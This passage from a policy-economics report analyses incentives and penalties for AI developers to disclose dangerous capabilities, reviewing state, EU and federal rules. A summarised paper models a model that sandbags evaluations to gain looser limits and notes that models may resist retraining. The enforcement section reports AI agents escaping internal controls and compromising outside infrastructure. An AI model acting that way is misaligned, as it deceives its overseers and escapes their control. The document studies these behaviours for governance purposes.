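At high persistence, a promise about the second stage nearly halves the price. It can't bring the price below 10, so the overseer would still need a penalty for silence or a reward for reporting, though a much smaller one. Monitoring in both stages would reduce the price to 1.9, but it would let a model with a known dangerous capability operate from the start.

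Suppose 30 of 100 developers have dangerous models in the first stage, and 27 of those models remain dangerous in the second because r is 0.9. If all 30 developers stay silent, dangerous models operate freely in 57 cases, counting each stage separately. If a promise to leave the second stage alone, together with some penalty, persuades them all to report, the number of cases falls to 27. If the overseer monitors the second stage instead and counts a monitored dangerous model as a fifth of a mistake, its loss is equivalent to 5.4 cases. Promising not to act on a reported danger can therefore be safer than threatening to act on it, if the threat would stop developers from reporting.

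That calculation treats the capability as equally harmful in both stages. A model that could barely break into a defended network in the first stage may do it easily and reliably after more reinforcement learning, and the overseer would have promised to leave the stronger version alone too. A safer promise would cover the capability only at the level the developer reported. But it would protect the developer less, especially if the developer expected further training to improve the model.

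Developers may also refuse to believe the promise, because they can foresee the pressure on officials to break it. If a model attacked a hospital months after the government learned that it could, officials would find it very hard to defend having done nothing. If a developer thinks there is only an even chance that the overseer will keep a promise to leave the second stage alone, the price of reporting is 14.5 instead of 10.

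Political turnover also makes a promise less credible. Laffont and Tirole assume that regulators can't commit, on the grounds that one administration can't bind the next. They add that a regulator that expects to be replaced cares less about the second period, which makes it even less willing to pay for early information. An AI overseer would face the same difficulty whenever a model's training and updates continued after the officials who made the promise had left office.

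### What a binding long-term agreement achieves

Laffont and Tirole show that if a regulator could bind itself for both periods, its best policy would be to offer the same terms twice and ignore what it learned in between. For any agreement with different terms in the two periods, choosing between those terms by lottery, with probabilities 1/(1 + δ) and δ/(1 + δ), would give firms the same incentives in a single period. Fixed terms that average the two do at least as well as the lottery, so the regulator can use the average in both periods. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, a study of regulating several firms over time, likewise describes the problem as essentially static when commitment is absolute, but considers full commitment unrealistic.

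This result holds when a firm's efficiency is permanent (r = 1). *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) models a firm whose costs can change over time in ways that only the firm observes, and a regulator that can commit to a policy for all periods. The best prices then depend on how much one period's costs reveal about later ones. According to Laffont and Tirole's summary of this line of work, when each period's costs are unrelated to the last, all the inefficiency falls in the first period. The firm knows no more than the regulator about its future costs when they sign the agreement, so they can agree on efficient terms for later periods.

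Low persistence would make a long-term agreement fairly easy for an AI overseer. A first-stage report would contain little information about the second stage, so the overseer could use new tests for its second-stage decision and lose almost nothing by disregarding the old ones. When persistence is high (r = 0.9), the old report is very informative, and the overseer would lose a great deal by disregarding it.

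In Laffont and Tirole's model, the project is always worth carrying out, and the regulator uses what it learns to pay the firm less. Ignoring that information loses the regulator money, whereas an AI overseer that ignores a dangerous capability risks the harm it exists to prevent. Their argument for ignoring earlier revelations is therefore much weaker for AI, although their explanation of why firms conceal information still applies.

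*Commitment and Fairness in a Continuing Regulatory Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1987) proposes a less demanding arrangement, in which the firm agrees not to quit as long as the regulator's later terms let it at least break even, given the costs it has already revealed. The paper includes an example in which both sides prefer this to no commitment. The arrangement can get firms to reveal their costs in the first period because they can no longer understate them, take the reward and leave.

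In an equivalent arrangement for AI, the developer might agree to keep later versions of its model under the overseer's supervision, and the overseer might agree that restrictions based on an early report will still allow some profitable use, such as monitored use. This would not work for a model with no use that is both safe and profitable, and developers of such models have the most to lose from reporting.

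### When both sides want to reopen the terms

An agreement can fail even when neither side breaks it, because both may later want to change it. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* gives the example of a firm and its insurer. Their contract keeps employment inefficiently low in some circumstances so that the firm has a reason to report its circumstances honestly. Once the firm's first-period choices have revealed those circumstances, both sides would gain from raising employment. But the paper shows that the possibility of this later change makes honesty no longer worthwhile, so the option to renegotiate is harmful when judged from the start.

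An overseer can have the same problem. In the earlier example, it promised to monitor reported dangerous models and restrict a random 10% of the others, which left it with a loss equivalent to 16 mistakes. Once the reports are in, every developer that stayed silent has a safe model, including the four out of 100 that face restrictions. Cancelling those restrictions would benefit both the four developers and the overseer, whose loss would fall to 12.

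But if developers expect the overseer to cancel the restrictions, silence is worth 20 to them and reporting only 18. So few developers with dangerous models would then report that the overseer could not trust the silent ones. It would have to monitor everyone, and its loss would rise to 24. The overseer therefore needs a way to refuse a change that everyone involved would welcome at the time, such as a statute that gives officials no power to grant exemptions.

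### When the AI model is the one hiding its abilities

The AI model itself might also hide a capability. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies a similar kind of economics to the model. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead people with private information to behave as the rule-maker wants. Here the rule-maker is a human who uses the AI, and the model has private information about its capabilities, knowledge and preferences. The paper uses "preferences" as a compact description of consistent behaviour, so the model need not have real desires.

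The human first commits to a set of rewards or permissions. The model then makes a "report", which can be its score on an evaluation. After that, it receives instructions, observes something about the world and acts. Because a more capable model can imitate a less capable one, but not the reverse, the rules have to prevent a model from pretending to be weak and then doing something dangerous with the access it gains. Bergemann and colleagues prove that any outcome the human could achieve with more complicated rules can also be achieved with rules that give the model no reason to misreport or disobey.

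A simple example applies this to sandbagging. The right action is a number between 0 and 1 that the model can see and the human can't. A model with bias b wants an action b higher than the right one, and a model with capability c can't take an action above c. The human can cap the model's actions, as with a spending limit. If the human knew b and c, the best cap would be the smaller of c and 1 − b.

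Suppose a weaker model has a capability of 0.8 and a bias of 0.1, while a stronger one has a capability of 1 and a bias of 0.4. The ideal caps are 0.8 for the weaker model and 0.6 for the stronger. The stronger model will deliberately score low to get the looser cap. This makes the evaluation useless, and if the two models are equally likely, the human can do no better than a single cap of about 0.71, which is too tight for the weaker model and too loose for the stronger one.

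If we swap the biases so that the stronger model is better aligned, the ideal caps become 0.6 for the weaker model and 0.9 for the stronger. The stronger model gains nothing by hiding its ability, and the weaker one can't fake the higher score, so the evaluation works as well as if the human knew everything. Bergemann and colleagues find that, in general, caps produce honest scores only if the cap never falls as measured capability rises. If bias rises and then falls with capability, the best policy gives some models in the middle the same cap.

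### What carries over to developers

In the numerical example, permissions alone can't produce honest reports. The condition on caps explains why, since the restriction on imitation applies to companies too. The overseer gives more freedom to developers that show less capability, so developers with dangerous models imitate those with safe ones. To get honest reports, the overseer has to attach something other than permission to them, such as a reward for disclosure or a penalty for concealment.

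Other results about AI models don't carry over to their developers. When several models have different beliefs about one another, Bergemann and colleagues show that scoring each model's report against the others' can produce almost any desired behaviour, provided the rewards outweigh whatever the models would gain by lying. Rewards in training are free and can be as large as the developer likes, but an overseer's payments and fines have limits. A developer can also change what its model wants, whereas an overseer has no comparable way to retrain a company. AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* describes this ability to change a model's preferences as a major difference from ordinary economics, where nobody can rewrite the preferences of the party providing the information. The agenda also warns that a model aware of its training may try to avoid being changed.

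Bergemann and colleagues interpret the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as public commitments that link test scores to deployment decisions. They assume that the rule-maker keeps its commitments, but an overseer has reason to doubt that a developer can. A company can also keep its word and still report a misleading score because its model underperformed on the test. Penalising the company for that score would not change the model's behaviour unless the company could have found the problem with better tests.

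Their framework has only one round of rules. They note that a long series of actions can count as a single choice, but leave open what happens when the rule-maker revises the rules after seeing the model's earlier behaviour. The two examples suggest that revision would be a problem if the stronger model is more biased, because an honest score would lead the human to tighten the cap, and the ratchet effect would return. If the stronger model is better aligned, the human would choose the same caps after learning the truth, so an honest score would not disadvantage it.

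### Fixed rules and new knowledge

Freixas and colleagues argue that a planner able to commit never does worse by committing, since it can commit to whatever it would have done anyway. They list several reasons why planners rarely commit. The planner can change its own rules, and its successor may feel no obligation to keep them. Detailed long-term plans for many firms take a lot of work to write. The planner may also learn something new, and a commitment that allows for this has to describe in advance how every possible discovery would change the terms.

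The last of these reasons is especially strong for AI, because the best test methods and the dangers worth testing for both keep changing. An overseer that had promised in 2024 to judge models only by that year's tests would now miss much of what matters. Laffont and Tirole point out that parties leave some decisions to discretion because they can't describe new technologies in advance, and that this discretion lets them use revealed information against one another.

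Commitment doesn't require terms that never change, however. Freixas and colleagues cite work by Bengt Holmström showing that a procedure for revising targets, announced in advance, can be better than a fixed target. An overseer could likewise promise to leave the second stage alone unless new evidence shows that the capability is much more dangerous than it seemed. If a developer expects the exception to apply with probability n when the capability persists, the price of an early report is

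10 + 10rn.

At r = 0.9 and n = 0.1, the price is 10.9. It rises to 14.5 if the developer suspects that the overseer will find a reason to use the exception half the time, the same price as for a complete promise that the overseer has an even chance of breaking. The exception therefore has to be narrow, and the developer must be able to check whether it applies, which is difficult when the new evidence is secret intelligence. Freixas and colleagues observe that if a firm can't see what the planner has learned, the rules must also give the planner a reason to be truthful. A developer could more easily trust a rerun of the original test against a stronger network than an official's statement that the threat has grown.

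An overseer could also delay using the information it receives. *Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution in Dynamic Economic Systems with Incentives and Learning* (Tian, 2026) studies a firm that pays a manager to run experiments and decides when to disclose the results. Disclosure rules change the manager's willingness to experiment, so the firm generally can't design disclosure and experimentation separately. Under certain conditions, the best policy is to disclose nothing at first and everything later. An overseer could follow this pattern by agreeing not to act on test results until shortly before release. The delay might be worth the extra candour while the developer is only testing a checkpoint, but it wouldn't be once staff had begun to use the model widely.

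Developers need to be able to revise their disclosure policies, since a promise to run a particular test loses its value once every new model passes. But a developer that can change its policy after seeing a bad result can avoid reporting it. Delaying when changes take effect helps little if capabilities tend to persist between stages. If a capability has a 90% chance of persisting from each stage to the next (r = 0.9), one found today has a 59% chance of still being present five stages later, so the developer knows a good deal about the models its new policy will cover. A better safeguard is to let the developer change the policy for future tests but require it to report anything it has already found under the old one, including any later reappearance of the same capability.

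## What penalties would make disclosure worthwhile, and do current laws impose them?

In the two-stage example, a developer that finds the network-breaking capability and reports it loses 19. An overseer's promise about the second stage can cut that loss to 10 but no further, so the overseer must also penalize concealment. The penalty needed depends on what the developer gains by hiding the capability and on the chance that the overseer finds out.

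### The deterrence condition

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of the same time and resources. Differences in what people stand to gain and lose can explain why some break a law that others obey, without assuming that offenders have unusual motives.

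For a developer deciding whether to hide a test result, let G be the gain from hiding it, p the probability that the overseer discovers the concealment, and F the fine. If the developer cares only about its average payoff, it will report when

pF ≥ G.

Suppose the overseer audits the model at the end of the first stage, and the audit has a 0.2 chance of finding the capability if the model has it. By then, a silent developer has already earned 10 that an honest one would have lost. If the audit fails, which has a probability of 0.8, the silent developer also operates freely in the second stage. Concealment helps it there only if the capability has persisted, which has a probability of 0.9, because otherwise the overseer would have left an honest developer alone too. The expected gain from concealment is therefore

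10 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 17.2.

The fine must be at least 17.2 / 0.2, or 86, which is more than four times what the developer could earn from two unrestricted stages.

A better audit reduces the necessary fine because it catches more concealment and stops more of it before the second stage. If the audit finds the capability 40% of the time, the gain falls to 15.4 and the necessary fine to 38.5. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment affects crime more than its severity does, and says that none of the prominent theories of crime explained why.

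Audits cost money, while collecting a fine costs little. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) restates Becker's argument that a government can therefore save money by auditing less often and fining more heavily, keeping the expected fine (pF) the same. In the paper's model, the best fine is the largest one the offender can pay.

### Look-back liability

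Now suppose the overseer audits again at the end of the second stage, with the same 0.2 chance of success. If the law requires a report only when the developer first finds a capability, and punishes an omission only when the overseer discovers it in the same stage, the second audit doesn't deter anyone. It also comes too late to restrict either stage. Under look-back liability, the overseer can fine the developer for failing to report in the first stage, whenever it discovers the omission.

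The second audit catches the developer if the first one failed, the capability persisted and the second one succeeds. The total chance of a fine is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.344.

The gain from concealment is still 17.2, so a fine of 17.2 / 0.344, or 50, is enough.

| Arrangement | Gain from concealment | Chance of a fine | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after the first stage only | 17.2 | 0.2 | 86 |
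| Audit after the second stage only, with look-back liability | 19 | 0.18 | 106 |
| Audits after both stages, with look-back liability | 17.2 | 0.344 | 50 |
| Same audits and liability, but honest reporters operate freely in the second stage | 8.2 | 0.344 | 24 |

The last row adds a promise that weakens the ratchet effect. Under this promise, a developer that reports in the first stage keeps its second-stage earnings, so it gains less by staying silent, and the necessary fine falls by about half.

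With look-back liability and an audit after every stage, the fine needed to deter concealment doesn't depend on how long the capability lasts. High persistence makes early silence more profitable, but it also gives the overseer more chances to discover it. Each further stage of successful concealment is worth 10 to the developer and exposes it to another 0.2 chance of paying the fine, so a fine of 10 / 0.2 = 50 is enough. If the only audit came at the end of the first of five stages, the fine would have to be about 174.

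These figures assume that the audits are independent. If whatever defeated the first audit always defeats the second, the chance of a fine stays at 0.2 and the necessary fine returns to 86. Finding the capability in the second stage also doesn't prove that the developer knew about it in the first. If the overseer can prove early knowledge in only half the cases the second audit uncovers, the fine must be about 63.

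### Letting developers correct an earlier silence

Look-back liability can discourage a developer that regrets hiding a capability in the first stage from reporting it in the second, because the report would reveal the earlier concealment. A lower penalty for developers that admit the concealment makes them less reluctant to report.

Kaplow and Shavell model self-reporting for offences in general. An offender who confesses pays a reduced fine, and inspectors examine only the people who haven't confessed. Offenders confess if the reduced fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by the probability of being caught. If the two amounts are equal, an offender expects to pay the same either way, so the reduction doesn't make offences more attractive. The government saves the cost of inspecting everyone who confessed, and offenders who dislike risk benefit from knowing what they will pay. Many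 laws already treat silence as worse than the underlying act. A driver who causes an accident and leaves without reporting it commits a crime in most places, and US law punishes failure to report a release of hazardous substances separately from the release.

For the developer, owning up has an extra cost. Kaplow and Shavell's offenders keep whatever they gained from the offence, but a developer that reports at the start of the second stage loses that stage's earnings. It will own up only if the reduced fine is no more than

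0.2F − 10.

A developer facing a full fine of 50 would disclose only in exchange for complete amnesty. If the full fine were 86, it would disclose in exchange for a reduced fine of up to 7.2.

This amnesty needn't encourage silence in the first stage. With a fine of 50, a developer that plans to hide the capability and admit it later earns 10 in the first stage but loses 10 on average from the first audit. If the overseer audited only after the second stage, the developer could earn 10 without any risk and then claim the amnesty. So the overseer should offer amnesty only where it has already had a chance to catch the developer.

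### When a fine can't be large enough

Some developers can't pay a fine large enough to deter them. Suppose the developer in the example has only 30. To deter it, each audit would need to succeed a third of the time with audits after both stages and look-back liability, or about 49% of the time with only the first audit.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a possible solution in which a company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on later evidence about its product. The regulator sets the terms so that a company that breaks the rules expects to lose money by entering. An AI developer could similarly deposit 50 before training and get it back if no audit finds concealment. The regulator could then easily collect the penalty, but the deposit would also tie up honest developers' money.

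An overseer can also withdraw permission to operate. In the example, suspending a developer for five stages costs it 50, as much as the fine. But suspension also hurts customers who rely on harmless models, whereas a fine only moves money from the company to the government.

Export controls can lead a developer to withdraw a model from all users, as happened in June 2026. According to the America First Policy Institute, the US Commerce Department imposed controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after officials learned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could no longer provide the models to foreign persons, including its own foreign staff, and it withdrew them from everyone. The department let some trusted partners regain access on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30.

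The threat of losing its best products for several weeks would probably deter a developer far more than a small fine, although the government was not punishing Anthropic for hiding anything. But the controls had a gap that matters for disclosure across training: in a reportedly leaked version of the order, they named the two models and didn't cover successors. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls. A developer has less to fear from a restriction that it expects to apply only to the current version.

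### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most advanced AI models. *California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

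The main duties in all three laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total, so a model can cross the threshold partway through its development. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

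Suppose the developer in the numerical example is in California and its test finds the network-breaking capability. SB 53 requires no immediate report, because a successful break-in during a capability test would not normally count as one of the critical safety incidents that developers must report. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

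Whether the developer has to report the capability later depends on what it does with the model:

- If staff use the model and the company assesses the catastrophic risk of that use, it must send the state a summary of the assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- If the company releases the model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time of release.
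- If the company only stores the checkpoint or continues to train it, no report is due.

The law requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal use, but it doesn't specify a test that the company must run on each checkpoint. A company that has done few assessments therefore has little to summarise, though it must still do any testing that its own framework promises.

SB 53's ban on false statements applies once training starts, because the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has started training a sufficiently large model. Such a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but staying silent doesn't violate the ban. The ban also exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

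These laws let a developer bind itself more tightly. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a promise in that framework to report dangerous capabilities at every training stage would be legally enforceable. But under SB 53, the developer can change its framework without the state's approval, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that dislikes a test result could therefore rewrite its framework before the next report is due and publish the justification up to 30 days later.

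New York's amended law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) closely follows California's. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and they report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A company needs that office's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries, whereas in California it can choose any reasonable schedule. Companies must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a large model in the state, but the registration covers owners and contact details, not capabilities.

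New York's office can also consider further reporting requirements through regulations, so it could perhaps request reports at particular training stages without a new law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also has a 72-hour deadline. From 2028, it requires a yearly audit by an outside firm that has no financial interest in the developer. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. It checks whether the developer has complied with the law and the developer's own framework, but it doesn't have to test the models. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though payment can't depend on the result. The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. It must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving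 it.

The three laws contain part of what look-back liability requires. A company violates them as soon as it makes a false statement, and the penalty clauses don't require the state to discover the falsehood during the same training stage, although other laws may limit how long the state can wait to sue. For five years, companies must keep the original text of anything they redact, which preserves some evidence. But if a developer had no duty to report a finding in the first stage, the state can't punish it for staying silent, even if the finding is discovered later.

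### The EU and federal rules

The EU AI Act requires disclosure earliest. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ operations of training computation, or of learning that it will. This can happen during training, but the threshold measures computation and reveals little about what the model can do. The company must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice, one way to show compliance, agree to run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's development and to send the Commission's AI Office a full report before release.

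The EU's duties generally concern models on the European market, so they may not apply to a model that a company keeps entirely to itself. Burnat and Davidson (2026) also note in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* that developers control much of the material behind the Act's documentation, including evaluation protocols and records of attempts to make models misbehave.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates no duty to report and sets no penalty. Under the order, US agencies are to set a classified threshold for advanced hacking ability and design a voluntary scheme. Developers may ask whether a model under development meets the threshold, and may give the government access to one that does for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise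 compulsory licensing or approval.

Without a fine, the deterrence condition fails no matter how likely the government is to discover a hidden capability. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. It adds that participants may face more probing questions about their training data and test results. Developers with something to hide therefore have the most reason to stay out, although they may join to avoid something worse, such as the export controls that came ten days after the order.

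| Law | When a report is due | What goes to whom | Internal use | False statements | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Release or substantial modification; every three months for internal use; 15 days after discovering a critical incident | Risk summaries to the public; internal-use summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | Covered if the company assesses its risk | Banned, with a good-faith exemption | $1 million per violation |
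| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but 72 hours for incidents | Risk summaries to the public; confidential reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Risk summaries and redacted audits to the public; confidential reports to the state emergency agency | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
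| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | On reaching or expecting to reach the computing threshold; before release under the Code; after serious incidents | Notification, model report and incident reports to the Commission or its AI Office | Largely outside the Act if the model never reaches the EU market | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
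| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, if the developer volunteers | Access to the model for the federal government | No duty; developers may ask about models under development | No rule of its own | None |

### How much concealment the fines deter

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.15 limits the fine to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected fine is at most $200,000, so the law deters a developer from hiding a capability only if hiding it is worth less than that. At the same chance of detection, the $3 million fine for later violations in New York and Illinois deters a developer only if hiding the capability is worth less than $600,000.

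California's fine deters a company from hiding a capability only if the company would gain less than $200,000 by doing so. A company that just meets the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in that much every three and a half hours. Over two months, about as long as a new model typically stays inside a company, it takes in roughly $83 million. If hiding a capability protected even 1% of that revenue, the company would gain about $830,000, four times the amount the fine deters. Detecting every violation would raise that limit only to $1 million. The fine is even smaller relative to what larger companies could lose.

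The EU's maximum fine grows with the company. At the same chance of detection, a fine of 3% of annual turnover deters concealment that would gain a company up to 0.6% of turnover, or about two days' revenue. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €60 million. This could deter a developer from hiding a minor finding, but perhaps not from hiding one that would keep its main product off the market.

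A developer may commit more than one violation. If it files four misleading quarterly summaries about the same capability and a court counts each one separately, the maximum penalty would be $4 million in California and could be $10 million in New York or Illinois. As with look-back liability, the possible penalty grows with the length of the concealment. But if the probability of detection is 0.2, even a $10 million penalty deters concealment only when the developer would gain less than $2 million from it.

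Smaller companies face fewer penalties. All three state laws forbid any developer of a sufficiently large model from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but their main penalty clauses apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. The America First Policy Institute mentions Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model. A company like that could train a very capable system while earning too little to face these fines.

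A developer that lies about a model's capabilities risks losing customers, staff and government contracts as well as being fined. If it would gain $10 million by hiding a capability and has a 20% chance of being discovered, discovery must cost it $50 million to offset the gain. California's fine would account for $1 million of that, and losses from damage to the company's reputation would have to make up the other $49 million. Those losses are hard to estimate, particularly when a regulator receives the evidence in confidence and customers never learn of it.

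Raising the fine may also encourage developers to produce less evidence. Burnat and Davidson model an AI vendor that chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Its customers decide how closely to monitor the system, and regulators can penalise the vendor only when they have evidence. The vendor makes its system only as easy to audit as customers require, because further openness costs money and increases its expected penalties. Customers who can't easily switch to another vendor also monitor less, since they can do little with what they find.

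In one worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. With customers locked in and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it to 0.37. Making it easier for customers to switch lowers it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The figures depend on invented inputs, but the mechanism applies to disclosure too. If a legislature doubled a fine and developers responded by halving the chance of detection, the deterrent would be no stronger. Burnat and Davidson therefore favour audit rights that the vendor can't weaken, along with liability for actual harm, which works even when nobody can check the vendor's precautions. A developer might still hide a capability if it expected the harm to come much later or to be hard to trace.

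### Enforcement so far

New York's law isn't yet in force and Illinois's audits are more than a year away, so only California's law, SB 53, has had time to produce an enforcement case. A September 2026 explainer carried by CNA describes the fines SB 53 allows but doesn't mention any being imposed. The public may not have heard about some violations, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, but it will contain only anonymised and combined information. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

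A recent incident shows how narrow the reporting duties are. In July 2026, according to CNA, OpenAI said that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. If nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, California's definition would cover this only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk. The law encourages developers to disclose more than it requires, but a developer could plausibly argue that it was free to keep such an event quiet.

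Federal agencies can sometimes apply older laws to AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, and publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. CNA concludes that a company may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if no data leaked, no consumer was harmed and the behaviour doesn't matter to investors. Members of Congress have proposed requiring early reports of dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

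### The case against heavier duties

California and New York both considered much larger fines. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly bill analysis. Other amendments added the good-faith exemption, limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed internal-use assessments from the public reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes similar cuts in New York, where a first violation could originally have cost a company $10 million and a later one $30 million, ten times the current limits. At a detection probability of 0.2, even a $30 million fine would have deterred only violations that gained the developer less than $6 million.

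Lawmakers have good reasons to be cautious. A law that fixed every test and training stage in 2025 would already need rewriting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which acting too early could entrench ineffective rules and acting too late could leave society exposed to serious harm. On this view, SB 53 is a way to gather evidence for better laws. It lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they do and gives the government some ability to check.

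A law meant to generate evidence depends on companies reporting bad results as well as good ones, and current fines give them little financial reason to do so. Uncertainty about which safety measures work is a strong reason not to prescribe them in detail, but a much weaker reason not to punish a company that knowingly hides its own test results.

Larger fines also cost honest developers more when audits wrongly accuse them. If each audit has a 2% chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer, a fine of 50 costs that developer an average of 1 per stage, a tenth of what an unrestricted stage is worth, and a fine of 174 costs it about 3.5. The good-faith exemption protects honest companies from some of these mistakes, but it also helps dishonest ones, because a developer can say that it believed a weak test. Look-back liability and repeated audits lower the fine needed to make disclosure worthwhile,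 although each additional audit is another chance to accuse someone wrongly.

Singh and colleagues consider a regulator that sees only a sample of a system's outputs and wants to set penalties that drive out every non-compliant provider while keeping every compliant one. They prove that this is possible only if any random mixture of non-compliant behaviours is itself non-compliant, so no penalties can achieve it for rules that fail this condition.

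Suppose a system must score above 0.5 on each of two safety tests. One model scores 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9, so both fail. A company that sends half its users to each model averages 0.6 on both tests and passes. If the regulator closes this loophole by rejecting any average scores that such a mixture could produce, it also rejects an honest company whose single model scores 0.6 on both.

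A long list of safety requirements is especially likely to have this problem. The result applies less directly to dangerous capabilities, because an overseer can ask whether any model succeeded even once instead of looking at an average. It also assumes that the regulator can't inspect the company, so it supports giving auditors more access at least as much as it supports weaker rules.

Another objection is that heavier fines for concealment don't give a developer any reason to test. A fine large enough to prevent concealment makes testing less attractive, because the developer can no longer test and keep the results quiet. Legislators who raise the fine therefore also need to specify some of the tests, but tests written into law too early could become the entrenched, ineffective rules that Singer and colleagues warn about.

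Differences between state rules make compliance more expensive. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, although the three laws share most of their definitions and let companies meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards. Kaplow and Shavell's model gives a more general reason for restraint. Because enforcement is costly, the best expected fine for an offence is usually lower than the harm it causes, and a sensible government lets some offences happen. That reasoning is persuasive for minor omissions, but it is harder to apply to a capability that could cause $1 billion in damage when the maximum fine for lying about it is $1 million.

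## Have developers kept their own promises to disclose?

Because fines are this low, outsiders depend on developers' promises for much of what they learn about a model. Developers have mostly kept promises to publish a particular document by a particular date. They have done worse on promises about how they would act once a model became dangerous, rewriting several of these as that point came closer. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer ran its tests on time during training.

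### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Two of the commitments were to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies, and to report publicly on models' capabilities and safety. The three-page text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept either one.

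In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own and checked each of the 16 companies against evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company independently, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

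All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. OpenAI had the top score but did not get the point for reporting its models' limitations.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Only the public-reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company could have briefed officials in private. Eleven companies scored nothing for protecting their model weights, but describing those protections in detail could help a thief. A company could also score points for things it would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues mainly criticize the design of the commitments, because nobody set up a way to monitor whether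 companies kept them. They recommend that signatories publish a progress report, for example six months after making such commitments.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 went further by mentioning risk assessments during training. But the companies promised to assess risks "as appropriate", so it is hard to show that any of them was late. The promise to have a safety framework is easier to check. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts twelve companies with such frameworks. If its count is complete, at least four of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul had none.

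Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its progress. As evidence, it cited its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had first published that framework in December 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the promise it made in Seoul can't be why it wrote the framework.

### What the current frameworks promise

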